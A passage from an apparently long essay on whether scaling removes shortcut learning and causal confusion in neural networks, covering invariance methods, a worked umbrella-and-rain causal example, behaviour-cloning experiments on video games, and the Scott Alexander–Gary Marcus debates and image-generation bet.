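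Their work on shortcuts used invariance. Suppose 95% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass, and 60% in another. The link between grass and cows differs between the sets, but the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose link to the label stays the same, so it should favour shape. The method requires knowing which set each picture came from, but text and pictures gathered from the web have no obvious division into sets.

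### What the two researchers said

Spurious correlations and shortcuts never came up in The Inside View's 2022 interview *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, even though the host introduced Caballero by his papers on out-of-distribution generalization. In the closest exchange, which was about robots, the host asked whether a model trained on YouTube videos would have trouble in the real world. Caballero thought it mostly would not, because YouTube has footage from every point of view and the model "just infers the context", as GPT-3 does. This is a short version of Branwen's pretraining argument. Caballero supported it with the analogy to GPT-3 and named no experiment.

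He did complain that many papers in his own line of research propose an inductive bias (a built-in assumption that steers what a network learns) that helps on an academic budget, without checking whether it still helps a model with a trillion parameters. The complaint has some merit when applied to methods for resisting shortcuts. Du and colleagues reported that an ordinary RoBERTa did better on HANS than a BERT trained with such methods.

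Caballero also cared less about a model's loss than about its scores on particular tasks, some of which improve for a while and then get worse. He described the whole problem of making AI safe as finding and fixing such reversals, and thought the hard part was knowing what to test. Although he did not make the connection, the same is true of shortcuts, since HANS exposed BERT's shortcuts only because McCoy and colleagues had guessed which rules to look for. He gave a median date of 2040 for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with a 10% chance by about 2035. These forecasts concern general progress and don't indicate how likely he thought it was that scale would remove shortcuts.

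Rish's interview began much closer to the objection. In the Towards Data Science Podcast's *Irina Rish*, released in March 2022, the host introduced the subject with a classifier that is shown cows only on grass and learns to detect grass instead. The episode's chapter list gives nearly seven minutes to invariant risk minimisation, followed by a section on the importance of scaling. In an undated abstract for a Fields Institute talk, *Towards General and Robust AI at Scale*, Rish also covered both invariance and scaling, and valued scaling laws as a way to compare methods.

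Two years later, Rish (2024) went further in a conference keynote, *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*. She retold the story of the cows and compared networks to lazy students who study to the test. Her lab had spent several years on the problem, she said, and large models had "kind of solved it". As evidence, she said that GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 could not, with much the same design, and that large models had advanced one field after another. This evidence is general and does not show that a model has stopped using backgrounds. In the CLIP tests on polar bears, published the same year, even the largest models lost accuracy when the background changed.

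Rish also argued that scale should help because a network needs good built-in assumptions when it has little data, but they hardly matter when data is nearly unlimited. Her example was image recognition, where convolutional networks, whose design reflects how vision works, do better on small datasets, while more general designs overtake them on large ones. This is a good argument about assumptions that the data can correct, but if cows stand on grass throughout the data, more such data will not stop a network from relying on grass to recognize cows.

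Alec Radford, who led the CLIP paper, addressed the problem more directly in the abstract for his talk *Some Thoughts on Generalization, Robustness, and their application with CLIP* (Radford, 2021). He called out-of-distribution generalization very difficult and proposed to "dodge the problem altogether" with large and varied pretraining data, as CLIP had done. He presented this as a hope, which is more cautious and easier to test than a claim to have solved the problem.

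### Seeing an umbrella and handing one out

Critics of the scaling hypothesis answer that even very varied data may leave a model causally confused, meaning that it mistakes something that accompanies an outcome for its cause. The term comes from work on imitation by Pim de Haan and others in 2019. In their example, as Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) retell it in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, a model learns to drive by copying people and brakes whenever it sees that the brake light is on. The light coincides almost perfectly with braking in the recordings, but it is an effect of braking rather than a cause.

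Confusion is harder to cure when the real cause is missing from the data. Suppose rain brings out umbrellas and also makes taxis scarce. On rainy days 90% of people carry an umbrella, and there is an 80% chance of a taxi shortage. On dry days the figures are 10% and 20%. Umbrellas themselves have no effect on taxis. A model sees who carries an umbrella and whether taxis are scarce, but not the weather. If S is a shortage, U is an umbrella and w is the weather, there are two different quantities it might need:

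P(S | U) = Σ P(S | w) P(w | U)

P(S | do(U)) = Σ P(S | w) P(w)

Both sums run over rainy and dry weather. The first is the chance of a shortage given that someone is carrying an umbrella, which is a sign of rain. The second, written with "do", is the chance if somebody hands them the umbrella, which is not evidence about the weather.

| Training data | Rainy days | Shortage, on seeing an umbrella | Shortage, on handing one out |
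|---|---|---|---|
| Dry city | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Wet city | 90% | 79% | 74% |
| Both cities equally | 50% | 74% | 50% |

A model trained on both cities will learn 74%, which is too high for the dry city and too low for the wet one. Ten times as much data from the same two cities would only make the 74% estimate more precise. Including the dry city in the training data does not help either, unless the model's input identifies the city.

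Knowing the city would correct the predictions but not the second error. In the pooled data, the chance of a shortage is 74% with an umbrella and 26% without one. A planner that took these figures to mean that umbrellas cause shortages would confiscate umbrellas to free up taxis, but the chance of a shortage would stay at 50%.

For this reason, causal confusion matters most when people use a predictor to make decisions. A model that only forecasts shortages can rely on umbrellas as long as the climate stays the same. Once the model acts, it breaks the link that made umbrellas a useful clue. Its actions can also change what it is predicting. For example, a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default. A language model has a mild version of this problem whenever it continues its own writing. In pretraining, every earlier sentence came from an author who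 may have known things the text left out. If the model makes a mistake early in its own text, it may treat the mistake as evidence from such an author and build on it.

### Replies to the causal argument

One reply, from Caballero, is that a large model will infer the context. A news report may name the city or mention puddles, and a deep network can form an internal variable for the weather without a label for it, which would help a great deal. But observation may not reveal whether that variable is the right one. If people with umbrellas took more taxis, umbrellas would cause taxi shortages, and the records of umbrellas and taxis could look the same as if rain caused both. Telling the two explanations apart requires further information or an experiment.

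A better answer for language models is that other people have already done the experiments and written about them. Pretraining text includes explanations that correlation is not causation and that the moon causes the tides, as well as reports of trials in which researchers changed one thing and measured another. Most people know that smoking causes cancer because they read it, not because they ran a study. It is therefore true but misleading to say that a language model learns only from observation, since much of what it observes is a record of interventions. Sceptics answer that a model may repeat such knowledge when discussing causes and still not use it in its own predictions. Warstadt and colleagues found a gap of that kind with grammar. The argument about text also hardly applies to a model trained on video or sensor readings without explanations.

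Another reply, similar to Branwen's, is that storing causes becomes more compact than storing correlations as a model has to account for more data. If rain has ten visible effects, a model can store ten links from rain to its effects or 45 links between pairs of effects. This is a plausible reason for a network to learn the causal structure, but not for it to drop the correlations. When a text does not mention the weather, an umbrella is still a good clue to rain, and a model trained to predict should use it. But the model must stop using that clue when someone asks about an action, and lower prediction error does not guarantee that it will.

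Radford's hope that broad data will leave little out of distribution has a different problem. It is less reasonable the less often people have done and recorded a task, and least reasonable for tasks nobody has done before, including some that people most want advanced AI to do.

The remaining option is further training after the model starts to act. Giving umbrellas to randomly chosen people for a few weeks would show that umbrellas have no effect on taxis, so the right fine-tuning data can answer a causal question that no amount of observation could. Pretrained models may also already contain the necessary features, as Setlur and colleagues found with CLIP and the bird pictures.

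The critics worry that fine-tuning by ordinary prediction on data from a new place may just teach the model that place's correlations. They also worry that if the model's actions change its surroundings quickly, it may do harm before anyone has collected enough data to correct it. How much fine-tuning can repair, and with how little data, is the least certain step in the argument and the one it depends on most.

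### A test with video games

Yue and colleagues measured causal confusion in behaviour cloning, the method of training a model to copy what people did in each situation. They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random signals. The right policy is to brake for obstacles and ignore everything else. Their measure is

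c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle),

which is high if the network responds to the obstacle and negative if it mainly responds to the light.

All the networks with at least one non-linear layer came close to the right policy, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have been enough, so depth helped by making the solution easier to find in training.

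The toy problem is an easy case for scale because the data contains the information needed to solve it. If each obstacle lasts 20 steps and is followed by 20 clear steps, a rule that copies the brake light is right 95% of the time. It fails at the first step of each obstacle, when the light is still off, and at the first clear step, when the light is still on. A larger dataset contains more of these counterexamples, which can help in the same way that a few hundred sentence pairs made RoBERTa rely less on word overlap. In the umbrella example, the data doesn't record the weather, so it contains no equivalent counterexamples.

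They then trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D games such as Doom and Quake from the screen image. The scaling experiments used up to about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours of human play. The models also received the player's previous actions, which created a shortcut. People hold keys down for many frames at a time, so a model can predict the next action well by repeating the last one and ignoring the image.

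To measure how far a model relied on the picture, they did the following:

1. Take a recorded sequence of frames and actions and divide it into ten chunks.
2. Replace each frame, with probability one half, by a frame from a different scene in the same game. Leave the actions as they were.
3. Compare the model's predicted actions at the end of each chunk with its predictions for the original sequence.
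4. Add up the differences, measured by KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

A model that only copies earlier actions would score zero. Scores rose with model size and the amount of data, except with only 30 million frames, the smallest amount tested. Human judges, who did not know which model had produced which video, also consistently preferred the play of larger models. Yue and colleagues conclude that simply scaling up models and varied data may be one practical solution to causal confusion in behaviour cloning.

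Prediction improved very little over the same range. For the largest model, they fitted the test loss, which measures how well the model predicted key presses, as L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336, where D is the number of frames. By that formula, increasing D from 30 million to 500 million lowers the loss from about 1.146 to 1.129, or 1.5%. This fits Branwen's claim that small improvements late in training can accompany important changes in what a model has learned.

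The results are good evidence that scale weakened one shortcut, copying past actions. They are much weaker evidence about causal confusion in general, because the score shows only that a model uses the picture, not which part of it. A grass detector would score very well, since its answer depends entirely on the frame. The score also kept rising after models began to overfit, and at some points in training a 600-million-parameter model scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million. For the main comparison, the researchers therefore used each model at its lowest test loss.

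Factors other than scale also helped. Yue and colleagues saw pronounced confusion when they had little data and when the main network predicted key presses and mouse movements directly, and they reduced it partly by adding a small separate network to make those predictions. Their full dataset also included some play in which a person took over when a model got stuck. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data, but they record what to do in situations the model's own actions had created, which is the kind of data the critics say a predictor lacks. A closer equivalent of HANS would change only the relevant part of a scene, for instance by removing the enemy and leaving the room as it was, and check whether the model stops shooting.

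## Scott Alexander bets that larger models fix the errors

The most public argument about scaling in 2022 was between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. Researchers already had several controlled tests of whether scale removes shortcuts, but Alexander and Marcus used none of them. Their main evidence was 15 prompts to which earlier models had given silly answers.

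Marcus had published the first nine in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He treated GPT-2 as a test of the view, associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn from experience alone, with almost no built-in structure. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, with no built-in grammar or concept of an object. It correctly continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but when the prompt named Mykonos instead, it wrote "Creole". It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had made. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

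The other six came from the 157 tests of GPT-3 that Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they printed six failures and answered in advance the objection that a different prompt might have worked. Given a story about someone drinking cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice, GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." It gave the right answer when a longer prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and offered two choices. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know beforehand which wording will work. Branwen was arguing that same summer that a failed prompt proves little, and their reply is a good answer to him for anyone who has to rely on the model.

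### Old prompts, newer model

Alexander had written in 2022 that the mistakes of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, would probably disappear after a few months of research. A reader called Vitor objected that fixing them would take an internal model of the world. In *My Bet*, published that June, Alexander defended his prediction by running Marcus's old prompts on OpenAI's latest language model. Four of them show the range of results:

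| Prompt (shortened) | Earlier answer | Newer answer | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four plates hold one cookie each. How many cookies? | 24, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" (GPT-2) | 4 | Right |
| You have a cold and drink cranberry juice with some grape juice in it | You die (GPT-3) | You take a sip to see if the taste is ruined | Right |
| You are a lawyer with a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | You wear the bathing suit to court (GPT-3) | You wear it, but know it is inappropriate and prepare excuses | Half right |
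| I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent... | Spanish (GPT-2) | Spanish | Debatable |

By his count, the newer model passed five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and 4.5 of the six that GPT-3 had failed.

Alexander thought "Spanish" was a reasonable answer about Trenton, because Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak fluent English. When he changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", the model answered "English". Another prompt described leaving keys in a pub and going home, and the model put the keys in the speaker's purse. After one rewording, it answered that the keys would be gone by morning. When he finally asked a direct question, it gave the answer he wanted, that they were on the table in the bar. The rewordings suggest the model contained the relevant knowledge, but Alexander could choose among them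 only because he already knew the right answer.

Alexander argued by induction. Critics find a simple task that a model fails and say the task requires real understanding. A year or two later a bigger model does it, and the critics find a harder one. This had happened with the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so Alexander expected it to happen with DALL-E 2's.

Alexander stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, would answer "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation as if it had just begun. A new version could fix that and still have nothing like human intelligence. He claimed that none of Marcus's examples had identified something such models could never do.

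### The questions Alexander left out

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the systems still lacked a model of the world, so anyone could find new failures in the same areas, such as physical and social reasoning. He cared about whether the general weakness recurred, regardless of how they did on particular prompts.

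His newest example used the instruction "Let's think step by step", which had recently raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning benchmarks. With that instruction added, Davis asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. Davis (2022) published more failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, calling them "somewhat cherry-picked" but typical of most of what he had tried.

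Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander had rerun only questions that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the original 157 tests, a success rate of 45%. Suppose GPT-3 had a 45% chance of answering each question correctly every time it was run. Rerunning it on six questions it had failed would then produce 2.7 correct answers on average, and at least four about a quarter of the time, without any improvement in the model.

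The real effect must have been smaller, because some questions are harder than others. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, also ran every example at a setting where GPT-3 always gives its most probable answer, so repeating those runs would have changed nothing. But when Davis reran the full set on the newer model, the improvement was modest. The newer model gave fewer absurd answers and got some questions right that GPT-3 had missed, but it also missed some that GPT-3 had got right. This rerun is better evidence than Alexander's six prompts. Marcus and Davis had also been selective, printing only failures in their article when GPT-3 had succeeded on almost half the set, though they published the full results separately.

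### Which model, and what the variants ruled out

Alexander called the newer model "an advanced version of GPT-3" and said it was bigger. Marcus called it InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for models it had trained to follow instructions. It was almost certainly text-davinci-002, the latest version available to users and the model whose Word-in-Context scores had varied so much with the layout of the prompt. Commenters in *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* recalled that many people mistook it for InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had given the top score.

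The model therefore differed from the original GPT-3 in its training, and OpenAI had announced no increase in size. Alexander's score of 4.5 out of six is evidence that OpenAI's models were improving, but it is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Comparing GPT-2 with the original GPT-3 is more useful, because the original GPT-3 was over 100 times larger and had no instruction training. An earlier LessWrong post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, reported that GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's GPT-2 examples tested in the post. But the questions were addressed to a simulated Stephen Hawking, so the prompt had changed as well as the model.

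Some people suspected that OpenAI was correcting published failures by hand. *Is OpenAI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, described one suspicious case. When asked why Donald Trump's tweets might correlate with distant economic events, GPT-3 had once invented explanations involving corn and krill. By March 2022, it replied every time that there was no known reason. To check for such corrections, Alexander also tried a similar example for each of Marcus's prompts and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. He did not publish the similar examples.

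Testing a model on a similar example can expose a memorised answer, but a shortcut may work on both versions. A model that repeats the number of plates gets the right answer for four plates with one cookie each, and the same rule works for five bowls with one apple each. To detect that rule, someone would have to put two cookies on each plate. Half the items in HANS break a shortcut in this way. Alexander's variants were evidence against patching, but they could not show how the model reached its answers unless some of them happened to break a likely shortcut.

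Neither side cited the artifact studies in these exchanges. Marcus mentioned two systematic studies of reasoning in his GPT-2 essay and later pointed to Dieuwke Hupkes's work on the limits of generalisation, but he never mentioned HANS or the papers by Gururangan and by Niven and Kao. These would have helped him by showing that models could be right for the wrong reasons, which his own examples of errors did not show. Tu and colleagues' finding that larger pretrained models did better on HANS would have supported Alexander more directly than 15 hand-picked prompts.

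### Five forecasts

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he argued that small models' failures are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while he put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called "irresponsible". By that estimate, GPT-3 was a thousandth of the brain's size. It reasoned badly but better than the much smaller GPT-2, so he thought its errors hardly showed that the approach must fail.

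Alexander also doubted that people have a separate ability to model the world. He suspected that they match simple patterns first and then deeper ones, and that the deepest patterns amount to a world model. He put the same prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against the model's 63%. On 15 prompts, that would be 11 correct answers against 9.5. The comparison shows that a mind can make such mistakes and later outgrow them, but not that the child and the model made them for the same reason. He said he was close to 50–50 on whether his account was right.

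Alexander ended with five forecasts, three of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here a system that most people would agree is generally intelligent. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*. He estimated a 90% chance that AI needed a new paradigm and an 80% chance that it needed symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can store and manipulate. His two percentages below follow from these estimates.

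| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Largely agreed |
| By 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague |
| AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague |
| It will do so without people deliberately adding symbolic systems | 66% | 20% |
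| It will need no new paradigm beyond extras such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% | 10% |

Marcus objected that he had never claimed proof. He thought the failures of such expensive systems were evidence for trying something else. He also cited the new 442-author paper on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The paper found that many abilities improved with model size but others did not, and concluded that progress on some would "require new approaches, rather than scale alone." This was stronger evidence than either side's prompts, although BIG-Bench could only measure the models that existed at the time.

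### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson continued the argument later that month in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker asked separately whether people think as GPT-3 does and whether scaling is a good way to build AI. On the first question, he noted that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. On the second, he doubted that each new GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, because huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He added that even if the blunders stopped, this would not show that human language works the same way. That point goes beyond the shortcut objection, because a method that never failed would not be a shortcut, even if it worked very differently from ours.

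Most of the debate was about whether "general intelligence" means anything. Pinker saw intelligence as a set of mechanisms for particular goals, so he saw no single quantity to scale up. Aaronson replied that a simulated Einstein running a thousand times faster would count as superintelligent on any reasonable definition. Pinker answered that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so running a thousand times faster would hardly help to search them. Aaronson pointed out that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding the right ones. These arguments don't bear on how GPT-3 answered its questions, but Aaronson did notice that Alexander's and Marcus's probabilities were much closer together than their rhetoric suggested.

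### The bet with Vitor

Alexander and Vitor had meanwhile agreed on a bet about image generation. Alexander gives the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025):

- On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image generator five prompts and collect ten images for each.
- The prompts were a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth; an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail; an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick; and a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.
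- Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every particular.
- The loser would pay $100, and Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five. In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen was not allowed to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He thought the result was "some evidence" that ordinary progress and scale were enough to improve compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a sentence specifies, but he did not claim that Imagen had mastered it.

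Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to check the pictures. Nine approved the best cat picture, five approved the best llama picture, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 without knowing which model had made which picture, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

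In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) compared Imagen to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Heinzerling had used the same horse three years earlier to introduce the artifact studies, but Marcus did not mention those studies. The closest he or Alexander came to the shortcut literature was Marcus's warning that neural networks often succeed by memorising or by generalising only to nearby cases. Marcus also recommended a much better test, Winoground. In its 1,600 items, a model must match pictures with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. As with lexical overlap in HANS, a model that ignores word order cannot tell the captions apart. People scored about 90%, and no model tested in the Winoground paper did much better than chance.

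Marcus also complained that Alexander had tried several models on only five prompts and allowed ten attempts at each. With ten attempts, a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would pass a given prompt 65% of the time and win the bet 77% of the time. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander stood by the phrase "some evidence" but accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how much five examples can show. He also insisted that Google had not misled him, since he had asked for the test himself.

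The score continued to depend on the judge:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A LessWrong user |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
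| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen's agreement |

Chen (2024) reports the January 2024 results in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten but the farmer in only two, and both counted as passes under the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gives the more generous score for Imagen 3.

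GPT-4o's success was much clearer. Alexander reported that it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms and twice announced victory without consulting him. Alexander agreed and apologised in *Open Thread 390*. He had won the bet, though by Surge's strict scoring the problems lasted well beyond the few months he first expected.

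### What GPT-4o could draw

DALL-E 2's mistakes looked like the result of a shortcut. Given an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut, as if it were arranging the objects in the most familiar way. Several of the prompts describe unlikely scenes that this rule would get wrong, so GPT-4o's five passes are evidence that it relied on the rule less. They are weak evidence that scale was responsible, because the two models differ in design as well as size. DALL-E 2 drew from CLIP's numerical summary of the prompt, whereas GPT-4o is a language model that generates images itself.

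In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He noted that the prompts had been public for three years and could have entered its training data. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus's own tests support Alexander on this point, since GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

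GPT-4o still failed on more complicated scenes. Marcus asked for five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and GPT-4o made mistakes in all four attempts. Alexander had seen similar mistakes when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick and holding a basketball and a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder that had a key. He compared them to the mistakes a person makes when trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. Marcus thought the failures reflected inherent limitations of language models, and predicted that similar ones would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

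Both explanations fit, because these prompts were longer than the ones in the bet and described stranger things. A test could separate the explanations by varying the number of objects and the familiarity of their arrangement independently. If Alexander is right, accuracy should fall as objects are added, even in ordinary scenes. If the model is still using a shortcut, it should do worse on arrangements that are less common in its training pictures, even when two prompts contain the same words, as in "an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick" and "a fox holding an astronaut wearing lipstick".
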